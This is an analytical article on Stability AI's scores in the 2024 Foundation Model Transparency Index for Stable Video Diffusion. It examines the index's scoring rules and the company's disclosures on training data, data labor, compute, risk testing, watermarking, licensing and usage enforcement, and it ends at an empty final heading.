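# Stability AI's 2024 transparency report on Stable Video Diffusion

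## From the October 2023 assessment to the May 2024 report

Stability AI's transparency report on Stable Video Diffusion publishes the company's answers to 100 questions about how it built, tested and released the model, which turns a still image into a few seconds of video. Stability AI is a British start-up best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. The questions come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI developers on what they make public. Stability AI submitted its answers in February 2024, and the Stanford team published the scored report in May 2024, giving the company 58 points out of 100. In October 2023, the same team had given it 47 points for an older image model, Stable Diffusion 2.

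The score measures only disclosure, so a company that fully describes a careless practice can earn a point that a careful competitor misses by disclosing nothing. The 58 points therefore mean little to a reader who doesn't know the scoring rules.

### The index and its scoring rules

A foundation model is a large, expensive model that its developer or other companies can adapt to many uses. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much the developers of these models disclose. They feared a repeat of social media, where companies disclosed little about how they worked and the public learned of the harm late. Their method, scoring with an index, comes from the social sciences. The United Nations uses one, the Human Development Index, to rank countries, and Ranking Digital Rights uses another to score technology companies on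 privacy and free expression.

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. One is whether the developer discloses the size of its model, and another is whether it discloses the wages it pays for data labor (creating, labeling or checking data). The indicators are grouped into three domains, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The domains are divided into 23 subdomains, such as compute, risks and usage policy. The team scores each developer on one model, its flagship.

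| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Stability AI, October 2023 | Average of ten developers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Data, data labor, computing power, training methods | 16 | 7.2 |
| Model | 33 | Size and design, access, capabilities, risks, safety measures | 13 | 14.1 |
| Downstream | 35 | Release, usage policy, user data, impact on society | 18 | 15.7 |

Two researchers score every answer independently and then discuss their differences. In 2023 they agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores, and in 2024 on 85.3% of 1,400. Most of the early disagreements arose because one scorer had overlooked a document or had read the indicator differently. The scorers initially disagreed on about one score in seven, which is a reason not to give much weight to a gap of two or three points between companies.

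The scoring is lenient. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they usually rounded half-points up and gave developers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also award the point when a developer explicitly states that it does not share the information.

A developer can earn points by stating that it does not do something, just as it can by describing what it does. The average score on data labor rose from 17% to 50% between the two editions, largely because three developers stated that they used no workers from outside their own organization. Several other developers had released their models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, and had apparently applied no safety measures to the model itself. They got no points for the indicators on such measures because they never disclosed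 that they had applied none. Some companies asked for a "not applicable" option, but each indicator could only be scored 0 or 1.

A developer gets no point for information it leaves unstated, even when the answer seems obvious. To score on the ownership of the training hardware, for example, it must explicitly name the owner. The researchers defend this strictness on the ground that anyone should be able to re-score a company and reach the same result without guessing what it meant to imply. The strictness is odd given that they may accept a vague answer. A company that knows the rules can gain points by writing down things it had thought too trivial to mention.

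### Stable Diffusion 2 in October 2023

For the first edition, the researchers gathered all the information themselves from documents that each developer had published by September 15, 2023. They also used their own judgment to choose each developer's flagship model, guided by how the company described its models. For Stability AI, they chose Stable Diffusion 2. For questions about distribution and use, they examined the API through which the company sold access to its models.

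Stability AI scored 47 points and ranked fourth of ten developers, behind Meta (54), Hugging Face (53) and OpenAI (48). The average was 37.

Stability AI's rank came from its score in the upstream domain. Its 16 points there were more than twice the average, and only Hugging Face, with 21, had more. The company earned both points for data access because Stable Diffusion 2 was one of only two flagship models whose training data the public could download. It also earned all four points for training methods and four of the seven for compute. OpenAI had only seven upstream points but finished one point ahead overall because it earned more for its evaluations and its discussion of risks.

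In the October 2023 assessment, Stability AI was open about what went into its model but had published much less about its tests. It scored one of seven points on risks, none of five on safety measures in the model, and none for evaluating the model's capabilities. It also missed the point for model size, which only Meta and Hugging Face received.

Before publication, Bommasani and colleagues sent each company its draft scores, with sources and reasons, and allowed two working weeks for objections. All ten companies replied, and eight, including Stability AI, contested particular scores. On average, those eight disputed 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points, so the results changed very little. The researchers had promised to keep the correspondence private, and there is no record of which scores Stability AI disputed.

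### The release of Stable Video Diffusion

Stability AI released its first video model a month after the index appeared. The earliest files in Stability AI's *stable-video-diffusion-img2vid-xt* (2023), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, date from November 21, 2023, with a license change the next day. The company announced the model as a research preview in *Introducing Stable Video Diffusion*. Anyone could download the code and weights, but the company warned that the model was not yet meant for real-world or commercial applications.

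Stability AI released two models. One produces 14 frames from a starting image, and the other, SVD-XT, produces 25, at frame rates the user can set between 3 and 30 frames per second. According to the company's *Stable Video Diffusion Image-to-Video Model Card*, the public page that describes the model's purpose, training and limits, the clips last four seconds or less. The company also warns there that some clips barely move, that faces may come out wrong, and that users cannot control the model with text.

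*Stable Video Diffusion* (Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper that the company's researchers wrote for the release, describes a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time, and a latent one does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing power. The researchers began with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model from the same family as the one the index had scored. After every layer that processes a single frame, they inserted a layer that relates frames to one another over time. They then trained the whole network of 1,521 million parameters, including the original layers.

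Their main argument concerns the order of training, which they divide into three stages:

- **Image pretraining.** The network takes over what Stable Diffusion 2.1 has already learned about still pictures.
- **Video pretraining.** The network learns motion from a large collection of clips at low resolution. The researchers trained it on 14 frames at 256 by 384 pixels for 150,000 steps, and then at 320 by 576 pixels for another 100,000.
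- **Video finetuning.** A much smaller set of high-quality clips raises the resolution to 576 by 1,024 pixels.

Blattmann and colleagues tested whether the early stages matter. In one experiment they trained two otherwise identical video models on about ten million clips, one starting from the image model's weights and one without them. Human judges preferred the first for both visual quality and how well the video matched the prompt. In another experiment they gave three models the same final finetuning and varied only the starting point. The model that had skipped video pretraining came last in the judges' ranking. The one pretrained on carefully filtered clips stayed ahead of the one pretrained on unfiltered clips, even after 50,000 steps of finetuning.

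The base model from the second stage takes a text prompt. To make it animate a picture, the researchers replaced the text input with a numerical summary of the starting image. They also fed the network a slightly noisy copy of that image alongside every frame it generated. In their tests, judges preferred the visual quality of the 25-frame version to that of two commercial rivals, Gen-2 and Pika Labs.

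A paper of this kind answers many of the index's questions, even though it wasn't written for the index. It covers the model's architecture, training objectives and stages of development. It says much less about wages, usage policies or the handling of user data, so the Stanford team needed that information from the company itself.

### The procedure in 2024

The second edition kept the 100 indicators and the standard for each, but the researchers asked the companies to report instead of searching public documents themselves. They said they made the change because a search can miss documents, the documents it finds may address a question only indirectly, and searching takes a lot of time. The change also let companies disclose information that was not yet public.

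In December 2023 and January 2024 the team wrote to the leaders of 19 companies. Fourteen agreed to take part, while Cohere and Inflection, which had both been in the first edition, declined. In February each company chose its flagship model and submitted its answers. Stability AI chose SVD. Two researchers scored the answers in March, and the scored reports went back to the companies in April. This time the companies could negotiate their scores over several weeks of e-mails and video calls, by clarifying answers or adding facts. Each company then checked its final report and approved its release. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the project's public summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), presents the results as a new baseline for the industry.

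In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank Ben Brooks, Carlos Riquelme and Paulo Rocha of Stability AI. They add that the thanks do not imply endorsement by anyone listed.

In 2023 the researchers had several times found material that satisfied an indicator even though the company did not think so. Now they assumed that a company knows its own documents best, and they entered a zero wherever it did not claim to meet an indicator. A careless or overworked respondent could therefore lose points for material that a diligent searcher would have found. Bommasani and colleagues report many cases in which a developer seemed to have misunderstood an indicator and so left out what would have satisfied it. But a careful respondent had a second chance in April, because new information now counted, as it had not in the first edition.

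Stability AI scored 58, equal to the average across the 14 developers, and placed seventh. The researchers regard the published files as a rudimentary form of the transparency reports that voluntary codes from the White House and the G7 governments call for. Stability AI had joined the White House commitments in September 2023. The index paper later appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025). The names "v1.1" and "2024" refer to the same edition.

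### How to read an entry

The report has an entry for each of the 100 indicators, with the question, the score, and five other fields. "Disclosure" contains the developer's answer, and "note" explains what kind of answer is enough. The third field lists references, and "justification" gives the reasons for the score. "New disclosure?" records whether the information was already public when the 2024 scoring began.

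The model size indicator, in the model domain, measures whether the developer discloses how large its model is. Stability AI reported 1,521 million parameters for SVD and received the point, as it did for all six indicators on the model's basic properties. The figure does not count as a new disclosure because the company had already published it with the technical paper in November 2023. Points like this are therefore evidence of openness at the time of release and can't be credited to the index.

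Stability AI scored 0 on the indicator for the owner of the hardware because its model card doesn't name one. The card gives the type and number of the chips used for most of the training and says that the company developed the model entirely in-house. This doesn't establish that the company owned the chips, which could equally have belonged to a cloud provider.

The score alone is a poor guide to how much an entry contains, because the researchers awarded some points for a bare denial and withheld others from answers they considered useful but short of the standard. Unlike the first edition, the 2024 reports show those insufficient answers next to the zero, and many readers will find the answers more useful than the total score.

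### The appendix of the model card

Most of the company statements quoted in the report also appear in an appendix at the end of SVD's model card. The appendix has eleven paragraphs and no subheadings, and it reads oddly to someone who has come to download the model. It jumps from the choice of data sources to human evaluators' pay, then to electricity consumption, safety tests, generation time, watermarks and the storage of users' votes.

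The paragraphs follow nearly the same order as the index's indicators, covering upstream questions first, then the model, then release and use. Many of the sentences are the kind of denial that the scoring rules reward, such as the statement that no other third party took part in development. One paragraph ends by ruling out further interventions "of the type described in the Foundation Model Transparency Index", wording meant for readers who know the index rather than for someone who only wants to animate a photograph. Stability AI's *stable video diffusion img2vid*, the page for the 14-frame model, contains the same text.

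Stability AI almost certainly added the appendix as a result of the 2024 scoring. A separate copy of its card for SVD-XT is 3,621 bytes, too small to hold both the appendix and the rest of the page. By late 2024 the file had grown to 8.16 kilobytes, and the difference is close to the length of the added text. For the 14-frame model, the revision history on Hugging Face lists three updates to the card after the original upload. Bommasani and colleagues report that Stability AI "significantly updated" SVD's card during the index process. This evidence suggests that the appendix was added between February and May 2024, though the exact day is unclear.

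The appendix is Stability AI's own statement, on a page that the company controls, and the Stanford team did not inspect its payroll or data center. When an entry in the report agrees with a sentence on the card, both come from Stability AI, so neither independently confirms the other. The card has also changed since the report came out. The file list for Stability AI's SVD-XT repository shows an edit to the page about eight months after the original upload, around July 2024, which was two months after the scorers had finished.

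## What the report says about data, labor and compute

Stability AI earned 17 of the 32 points in the upstream domain. It received full marks for data labor and no points for data access.

| Subdomain | Points | What the indicators ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 10 | Size, sources, creators, selection, curation, augmentation, harmful content, copyright, licenses, personal information |
| Data labor | 7 of 7 | Use of workers, employers, countries, wages, instructions, protections, outside partners |
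| Data access | 0 of 2 | Whether outsiders can search or download the data |
| Compute | 3 of 7 | Amount of computation, duration, hardware, its owner, energy, carbon emissions, other environmental effects |
| Methods | 3 of 4 | Training stages, objectives, software frameworks, other dependencies |
| Data mitigations | 0 of 2 | Steps to protect privacy and copyright |

### From 577 million clips to 152 million

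Stability AI received its four points on data for describing how much video it had and how it processed it. The fullest description is in the technical paper. Blattmann and colleagues started with a collection of long videos, but don't say where it came from. They used software to split the videos wherever the scene changed, running it at three different frame rates to catch slow fades as well as hard cuts. The resulting Large Video Dataset (LVD) has 577 million clips that last 11.6 seconds on average and add up to 212 years of footage. With about 11 clips per video, LVD must come from roughly 52 million videos.

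Many of the original clips were poor training material. A model trained on static scenes learns to produce them, and early versions of the model tended to generate videos full of text. The researchers therefore scored every clip on its motion, its visual appeal, how much of the picture was covered by text and how well the caption matched the picture. They removed the 25% with the least motion, the 25% with the most text, the 25% with the least appeal and the 50% with the worst captions. If the filters had been independent, about 122 million clips would have remained. The filtered dataset, LVD-F, has 152 million, presumably because many clips failed more than one test.

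Software generated hundreds of millions of captions for the video clips. One program described the middle frame of each clip, another described the whole clip, and a language model merged the two descriptions. The researchers trained a model on each kind of caption, and human judges preferred the one trained on middle-frame captions. The researchers then used middle-frame captions half the time and each of the other two kinds a quarter of the time.

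According to the model card, Stability AI either judged a source safe or ran an in-house filter for sexual content on it, so some footage may never have gone through the filter. The company doesn't explain in the card how it decided that a source was safe, how accurate the filter is or how many clips the filter removed. Asked how it selected its sources, the company states that it used every source it had considered, but this answer doesn't identify any of them.

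In finetuning, the last stage of training, Blattmann and colleagues used about one million clips for the released models and 250,000 for the experiment that tested whether video pretraining helps. Their step counts and batch sizes (the number of clips the model processes in each step) imply that the model went through LVD-F about twice, but through the million finetuning clips about 38 times. Although the model processed the finetuning clips most often, the paper has very little about them beyond their motion, steady camera work, good captions and high visual quality.

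### What Stability AI withheld

Stability AI does not name any source of its video. It also got no points for the questions about who created the footage, whether it is under copyright, which licenses apply and whether it contains personal information. Outsiders cannot search or download LVD, although the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 had been public. The company also missed the two points for data mitigations, on privacy and copyright. Given how the team scored denials, it would probably have earned them by stating plainly that it had taken no such steps.

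Most of its competitors disclosed just as little. Bommasani et al. found only one developer, the group behind the code model StarCoder, that scored on creators, copyright, licenses and personal information. The average score for data access fell from 20% to 7% between the two editions. The researchers attribute the decline to legal risk, because a company that opens its data may face claims over any copyrighted, private or illegal material in it. Some developers cited this risk when they declined to answer. The researchers concluded that these developers generally had the information but chose not to publish it, while others had never collected it or couldn't get all the necessary departments to approve its release. Bommasani et al. do not record which reason, if any, Stability AI gave.

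The legal explanation fits the company's situation. VentureBeat's *Stable Video Diffusion is now available through Stability AI API*, from December 2023, noted that some people questioned the source of the company's training data, and pointed to a Stanford Internet Observatory report on LAION-5B, the free dataset behind earlier Stable Diffusion models. The Observatory had been able to find child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B because the dataset was open to inspection. This is a strong argument for open data from the public's point of view, but a company's lawyers could see it as a reason to keep training data closed.

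In a copyright suit, the photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI and two other firms of using at least 100,000 of its car photos without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The suit concerns image generators, not SVD, but a film studio that could search LVD for its own footage might well bring a similar one.

### Later statements about the training data

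Stability AI has since published a little more about its data in general in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025. The company writes that the data for its image, video and 3D models comes from open datasets and "responsibly sourced and publicly available websites". It says it doesn't collect from adult sites or the dark web, or intentionally from behind paywalls. It also checked a subset of its current training data against lists of known child abuse images and found no matches. The document doesn't name any datasets or mention SVD, which the company trained before April 2024. Publicly available websites can contain copyrighted work, so the statement doesn't show whether the company had licenses for the data.

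A California law, AB 2013, should have led to a fuller answer from Stability AI. It covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 and made available to Californians, whether or not they pay (California Legislature, 2024). SVD was released in November 2023, which falls within those dates. Developers had to post a summary of their training data on their websites by January 1, 2026. According to the California State Assembly, developers must state in the summary whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain. This overlaps with the index's copyright question, which Stability AI had left unanswered. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law has few exemptions and apparently applies well beyond the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures.

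No such statement from Stability AI about SVD has been found. In April 2026 the company's website had no training-data page in its menu or among its legal links, and in December the home page menu still didn't list one. A page could exist elsewhere on the site, but the company has not made it easy to find.

Stability AI has been more forthcoming about music. The website for Stable Audio, its music generator, has a training-data page that lists AudioSparx, a stock audio library, as the only supplier for the first models. AudioSparx let its artists opt out. Stability AI apparently doesn't object to naming a source when it has a license. This is consistent with the legal explanation for its silence on video, though it doesn't prove it.

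### Seven points for data labor

Stability AI got all seven points on data labor, six of them based on one sentence in the transparency report: "No human labor is involved." The scorers accepted this denial as a complete answer to questions on topics such as wages and employers.

On the model card, Stability AI makes the weaker claim that no "explicit" human labor went into preparing the training data. It adds that it used people extensively to evaluate the model's outputs. The evaluators were fluent English speakers, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada. The company hired them through Amazon SageMaker, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and paid them $12 an hour. Elsewhere in the transparency report, the company says that human preferences guided how it filtered the clips, which is hard to reconcile with a flat denial of human labor.

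In the technical paper, Blattmann and colleagues describe how they tested filters on a random sample of 9.8 million clips from LVD. For each property they wanted to filter on, such as motion, they made three smaller versions of the sample by removing the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% of clips. They trained one model on each version and one on the full sample, then generated videos from the same 64 prompts with all four. Workers compared the videos in pairs and voted on which looked better and which followed the prompt more closely. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and used them to decide how much to remove from the whole of LVD.

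The workers in this study judged only generated videos, but their votes helped decide which training clips the researchers kept. For each property, workers compared four models in six pairs, using 64 prompts and two questions. With about three votes on each comparison, that comes to some 2,300 votes per property, or 9,200 for all four properties. The researchers discarded 425 million clips based on those votes, though they sometimes overruled the workers. For motion, the unfiltered sample had the highest combined rating, but the researchers still removed the most static quarter of clips because they cared more about visual quality than about how well the videos followed the prompts.

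Stability AI's score depends on whether the workers' comparisons count as data labor. On a narrow reading they don't, because the workers neither made nor labeled any training data, and the company keeps all seven points. On a broader reading they do, because the purpose was to clean a dataset by determining which clips to keep. The score would then be five or six out of seven. Stability AI would still earn points for describing the work, the hiring platforms, the workers' countries and their pay. It would probably keep the point for outside partners too, since it names the platforms and says no other third party took part in development. It would lose the point for labor protections, about which it discloses nothing. The point for instructions is doubtful, because the paper shows the screens the workers saw but doesn't reproduce a full set of instructions.

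Bommasani et al. seem to favor the broader reading in their own paper. They credit Stability AI as the only developer to disclose both its use of external data labor and the wages it pays, and they leave it out of their list of three developers that use no outside workers. Yet Stability AI's score in the transparency report rests largely on the claim that there was no such labor. Leaving it off the list also raises their industry average for data labor. They calculate an average of 36% for the 11 developers not on the list, but this falls to 30% without Stability AI, which received full marks.

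Blattmann and colleagues describe the 250,000 clips in their finetuning experiment as "pre-captioned" but don't explain who or what wrote the captions, or how they selected the million clips for the released models. If people wrote the captions or picked the clips, the denial would be wrong even on the narrow reading.

### Training methods

The technical paper is most informative about methods, where Stability AI got three of the four points. Before adding any video layers, Blattmann and colleagues trained the image model for 31,000 steps to adapt it to a new schedule of noise levels. The loss, which training reduces, is the squared difference between the clean original and the network's reconstruction of it, with a weight that depends on the amount of noise. At higher resolutions, they shifted the training toward noisier examples, which they found important for good results.

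### 48 chips or 384

Stability AI got three of the seven points on compute, for its hardware, energy use and carbon emissions. It lists the hardware in the transparency report as 48 A100 GPUs, a type of Nvidia processor common in AI training. But on the model card, it writes that most of the training ran on "48 * 8 A100s", which is 384, probably in 48 machines with eight chips each.

The larger number, 384 chips, is almost certainly correct. At full resolution, Blattmann and colleagues trained on batches of 768 clips, which is two clips per chip with 384 chips and 16 per chip with 48. In a smaller experiment, where they adapted SVD to show an object from several angles, they put two clips on each chip. Sixteen clips would have far exceeded a chip's memory unless the chip processed them a few at a time. The transparency report therefore seems to understate the hardware by a factor of eight,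 though the company still received the point.

The card gives totals of about 200,000 GPU-hours, 64,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 19,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on 384 GPUs | 200,000 hours ÷ 384 | About 22 days |
| Training time on 48 GPUs | 200,000 hours ÷ 48 | About 174 days |
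| Average power per GPU | 64,000 kWh ÷ 200,000 hours | 0.32 kW |
| Carbon per unit of electricity | 19,000 kg ÷ 64,000 kWh | 0.3 kg per kWh |
| Training operations at 40% utilization | 200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion per second × 0.4 | About 9 × 10²² |

The power figure is plausible for the chip alone, since the server version of the A100 draws at most 0.4 kilowatts. That figure leaves little for the rest of the machine or for cooling, so the data center probably used more electricity than the model card's figure. The carbon figure is also plausible, but it depends on the local power grid, and the company doesn't disclose where it trained the model.

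The last row depends on an assumed utilization, which is the part of a chip's rated speed that a real training run reaches. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Bommasani et al. report that another developer, Writer, trained its model on 1,024 A100s for 74 days and put the total at 8.2 × 10²³ operations, which implies a utilization of 40%. (Writer also reported 910,000 GPU-hours, but that is only half of what 1,024 chips would accumulate in 74 days and would imply an implausible 80%.) The 40% is a rough guide for SVD, which at that rate took about a ninth as much computation as Writer's model. Utilization between 30% and 50% gives a range from 7 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

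Stability AI still got no point for the amount of computation or for the duration, because it gave a total in GPU-hours. The index normally expects computation as a number of operations and duration as a continuous period, such as three weeks. A reader could convert the total into operations only by guessing the utilization, which the company never published. Converting it into days would mean choosing between two chip counts and ignoring the company's remark that some stages used more or fewer chips. The scorers had good reason not to guess, since the company's numbers allow for anything from three weeks to nearly six months.

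## What the report says about risks, release and use

Stability AI earned 16 of the 33 points in the model domain and 25 of the 35 in the downstream domain. It scored well where publishing the weights, a technical paper and the terms of use was enough, but badly where the index required test results or facts about the model's users.

| Subdomain | Points | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model basics | 6 of 6 | Input, output, components, size, architecture, documentation |
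| Model access | 3 of 3 | How outsiders can obtain and use the model |
| Capabilities | 3 of 5 | Description, demonstration and testing of what the model can do |
| Limitations and inference | 3 of 5 | Weaknesses, and the time and computation needed to generate output |
| Risks | 1 of 7 | Description, demonstration and testing of possible harms |
| Model mitigations | 0 of 5 | Safety measures in the model and tests of them |
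| Trustworthiness | 0 of 2 | Tests of reliability and whether outsiders can repeat them |
| Distribution | 6 of 7 | Release process, channels, products, detection of output, license, terms |
| Usage policy | 3 of 5 | Permitted users and uses, enforcement, explanations, appeals |
| Model behavior policy | 3 of 3 | What the model itself may and may not do |
| User interface, user data, updates, documentation | 10 of 10 | Disclaimers, privacy, version history, guidance for developers |
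| Feedback | 2 of 3 | Ways to give feedback, summaries of it, government inquiries |
| Impact | 1 of 7 | Monitoring, applications, sectors, people affected, usage, geography, redress |

### What open weights and a paper earned

The nine points for model basics and access follow largely from the technical paper and the open weights.

One of the nine answers is wrong, however. The company lists the model's input as text, and Bommasani et al. repeat this in their overview of the 14 models. Both released models take a still image, and users can't control them with text. The mistake probably comes from the technical paper, in which Blattmann and colleagues present text-to-video and image-to-video generation under one name. The same confusion appears in the sample code on SVD-XT's Hugging Face page, which passes the model a sentence about a man playing a guitar along with the picture, and in Nvidia's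 catalog, where Nvidia tagged the model "Text-to-Image".

The error did Stability AI no harm, but it matters for the rest of the report because the company's whole account of the model's risks depends on the input being an image.

Stability AI reports that the 14-frame model takes about 100 seconds to generate a video on one A100 with the default settings, and the 25-frame model about 180 seconds, or roughly seven seconds per frame. When it began selling access through its API in December 2023, it advertised an average of 41 seconds for a two-second clip, with 25 generated frames and 24 more that software interpolated between them. That is more than four times as fast as the 25-frame model with the default settings. Stability AI notes on the model card that users can trade quality or memory for speed, but doesn't say which it traded in the hosted service.

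### The risk argument and its two percentages

Stability AI argues that SVD is safe in four sentences of the model card. The model produces a short clip that closely follows an input picture. Because someone has to supply that picture, Stability AI says, the risks of "disclosing specific material or novel unsafe content are minimal." "Disclosing specific material" presumably means reproducing something from the training data.

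As evidence, the company cites independent red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. It says they agreed with its conclusion with high confidence, and gives a figure of ">90%" for "various areas" of the testing. It doesn't name the red-teamers or link to any findings.

It isn't clear what the 90% measures. It could be the testers' confidence in their conclusion, which would be an opinion rather than a measurement of the model. It could also be the share of attempts that produced a harmless clip. In that case, one attempt in ten would produce an unsafe clip, and a person who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting at least one. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as they like.

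To check the claim, a reader would need to know who the testers were, which pictures they used, how many attempts they made, what they counted as unsafe, and the result for each of the "various areas", since the average can be high even when one area has a bad result. Most importantly, the reader would need to know whether the testers used the weights alone or the company's website, where filters screened both the pictures and the clips, because a good result on the website would be little evidence about the model that people download.

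The index has separate indicators for tests of unintentional harm, such as bias, and intentional harm, such as disinformation. Two more cover whether outsiders could reproduce those tests, and another covers third-party risk evaluations. Stability AI's single figure doesn't separate the two kinds of harm, and nobody could reproduce a test from it. The scorers gave the company no points for evaluation. Its one point on risks was most likely for describing them, which 12 of the 14 developers did.

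The trustworthiness claim is even weaker. According to the card, the external evaluations led to ">95% confidence in real, trustworthy videos". "Real" may mean that the clips looked realistic, but realism makes a clip of something that never happened less trustworthy. The company also warns on the card that it didn't train the model to represent people or events truthfully. Its score stayed at zero on both trustworthiness points.

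### A photograph as a starting point for misuse

The argument about the supplied image is partly right. SVD doesn't let a user type a famous person's name and a degrading scene, as a text-to-image model does. Its clips are also short, the motion is unpredictable, and faces may come out wrong, which makes it poorly suited to targeted fakes.

But the need for a picture is hardly an obstacle, because photographs of most people are easy to find online. From a photograph of a real person, SVD can make a fake video showing several seconds of movement that the person never made. If the starting picture is already abusive, perhaps because another model generated it, SVD can turn it into an abusive video. The argument covers what the model might add to a harmless picture, but not users who choose a harmful one.

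Tests of Stable Video Diffusion as released wouldn't cover versions finetuned from it. Anyone can finetune open weights, as Blattmann and colleagues did to make the model show an object from several angles, and someone else could train it for a harmful purpose.

Stability AI has acknowledged this kind of misuse elsewhere. In April 2024, while the Stanford team was still finalizing the scores, the company joined a set of child safety commitments led by the nonprofit Thorn. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* describes services that "nudify" existing content of children, starting from an ordinary picture, and calls them a severe violation of children's rights.

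New plaintiffs in a class action against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI allege that the companies' tools were used to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands*). The allegation concerns images, not video, and is not evidence that SVD in particular was misused. But it involves harm to identifiable people, which a safety case has to address even when the user supplies the likeness.

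### The watermark

Stability AI relies mainly on an invisible watermark to make SVD's output detectable. According to the model card, the company's inference and demonstration code adds one to each frame by default, using the Python library imWatermark. The library hides a short string of data in the pixels, and software that uses the same scheme can read it back.

The watermark is in the code around the model, not in the weights, so a user who wants unmarked clips can delete that step or run the weights with different software. The instructions on the Hugging Face page already use different software, a popular library called Diffusers, and the company's statement covers only its own code. The watermark can therefore help identify clips from people who have no reason to hide a clip's origin, but it won't stop people who want to hide it.

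In April 2024, Stability AI promised to "include content provenance by default in any image or video that our models output." Provenance is a record of where content came from. A year later, Stability AI acknowledged in its annual integrity report that it had not implemented provenance during generation for its openly released models. It had done so for its API, attaching signed metadata with the model's name and version under the C2PA industry standard.

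This admission seems to conflict with the default watermark described on SVD's model card. The company may count only C2PA metadata as provenance, in which case both statements are true. In the same passage, it reports that other kinds of watermark had reduced the quality of its images. Either way, by its own account, the company had not kept the promise for the models that people can download.

### From a research license to a commercial one

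Stability AI kept SVD out of commercial use for only about a month. In December 2023 it added the model to its paid API and promoted it for advertising, film, television and games. Customers could buy a membership to run the company's models on their own machines.

The license on the free download changed more slowly. In a copy of the Stability AI repository from around July 2024, the label still includes "nc", for non-commercial. The replacement, the Community License dated July 5 (Stability AI, 2024), permits free commercial use by businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million, while larger ones need a separate agreement. The repository's label no longer includes "nc", and the model card now says SVD is intended for commercial and non-commercial use.

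The Stable Video Diffusion weights had stricter license terms when Stability AI was scored on them in May 2024 than they have today. The change wouldn't have affected the score, because the index gives a point for disclosing a license, whatever its terms.

### Rules, and the website where they applied

Stability AI's acceptable use policy applies to everyone who uses SVD, including people who download it. Users must be at least 18. They may not use the model to break the law, harm children, spread hateful content or deceive others. On the card, the company also prohibits obscene uses and forbids users to submit starting images designed to get past its filters.

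The company enforced these rules only on its own website, stablevideo.com. The site displayed a warning and ran one safety check on the uploaded picture and another on the finished clip. The company takes no responsibility for interfaces that others run. For the open weights, it relies on the filtering of the training data, which it says reduces the risk only "to some extent".

This arrangement earns points on the index because the index measures whether a developer explains its enforcement, not how much of the model's use the enforcement covers. Stability AI got three of the five points on usage policy. It probably lost the other two because the card doesn't mention whether the company explains its decisions to users it penalizes or lets them appeal. In the later integrity report, the company says it does both.

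The index has three indicators on a developer's model behavior policy, which governs what the model itself may do, whatever the user requests. Stability AI earned all three by stating that no further behavior interventions apply to the model, a sentence that also appears in the card's appendix. Oddly, it got none of the five points for model mitigations, even though a developer can also earn the first two, for describing and demonstrating mitigations, by stating that it has none.

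Nearly the same fact earned three points in one place and none in another. The most likely reason is procedural, as Stability AI may not have claimed the mitigation indicators, which meant an automatic zero. A less charitable explanation is that the sentence doesn't clearly say the company had done nothing, because it begins by setting aside "other mitigations and conditions described here". Saying so clearly under the mitigation indicators would probably have earned the company two points without making the model any safer.

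The enforcement that Stability AI described in 2024 has since ended. The company closed StableVideo.com on April 25, 2025, according to its notice *StableVideo.com has been deprecated*, and directed users to its API, its Stable Assistant product and Lavaflow Motion, an unaffiliated platform. It had disclaimed responsibility for such third-party interfaces on the model card. Refunds for unused purchased credits were to begin the same day the site closed. The notice doesn't mention the stored votes on users' videos, although the handling of that data had helped the company earn full marks for user data protection.

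Stability AI deprecated the API version on July 24, 2025, and Nvidia has also deprecated the version it hosted. Stability AI's *How to Access Stable Video Diffusion* now covers only how to download the weights and run them on one's own hardware. People who follow these instructions get the model without any filter on input images or output videos.

In August 2026, the model card still named stablevideo.com as the place where Stability AI enforces its rules, although the site had closed 16 months earlier.

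### Downloads as a measure of use

The impact subdomain covers what happens after release, including how many applications depend on the model, which industries and people it affects, and where they are. For five of the seven indicators, Stability AI pointed to the download figures on Hugging Face. The scorers accepted this answer for only one indicator, almost certainly the one on downstream applications, since no developer scored on affected sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics.

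Even that point was generous, because downloads are a poor measure of how many applications use the model. One application can cause many downloads, for example when a company's servers fetch the weights again each time they restart. A download may also lead to no application, if someone tries the model once and deletes it. Downloads are an even worse measure of how many people the model affects. A developer can download SVD once and offer it to a million customers, and the count includes neither those customers nor the people in the photographs they upload.

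An August 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page shows 144,447 downloads of SVD-XT in the previous month. This is good evidence that people still use the 2023 model even though its hosted versions have closed. The downloads could come from a few hundred busy servers or many thousands of hobbyists.

Stability AI had better information about its own website, stablevideo.com, where it could count users, the clips they made and the uploads its filters blocked. The card still includes the company's statement that it "might also consider" publishing total usage figures for the site "on reaching some milestones". No such figures have been found, and the site closed without the company saying whether it had reached any milestone.

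### The integrity report

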